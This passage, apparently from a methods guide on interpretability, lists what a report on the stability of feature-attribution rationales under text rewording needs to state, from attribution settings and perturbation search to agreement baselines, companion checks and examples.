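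Attribution methods have hidden settings as well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to five choices that authors often leave unstated, including what counts as an absent feature and which reference input the method uses. A reader can interpret a stability score only if the report gives these details:

- **Rationales:** the classifier, the method and its settings, the rule that turns scores into a mask, and the average rationale length before and after the change.
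- **Changed texts:** how the researchers made them, whether they drew them at random or searched for the worst one, how many attempts the search made, and who checked the results.
- **Excluded pairs:** how many pairs failed each validity check, how many had a different predicted label, and how far the probability moved in the remaining pairs.
- **Comparison:** the alignment rule, the number of selected tokens without a match, the agreement measure and any correction for chance.
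- **Repeat runs:** the agreement between two runs on the same text, using the same measure, and the gap between this baseline and the rewording score with its margin of error.
- **Training runs:** the number of seeds, the range of the gap across them, and the agreement between different models' rationales for the same text.
- **Companion checks:** sufficiency and comprehensiveness, how the researchers removed words, and the same scores for random rationales of equal length.
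- **Label-reversing edits:** how often the new rationale includes the words that reversed the label.
- **Examples:** several randomly chosen pairs with low agreement, printed in full with both rationales.
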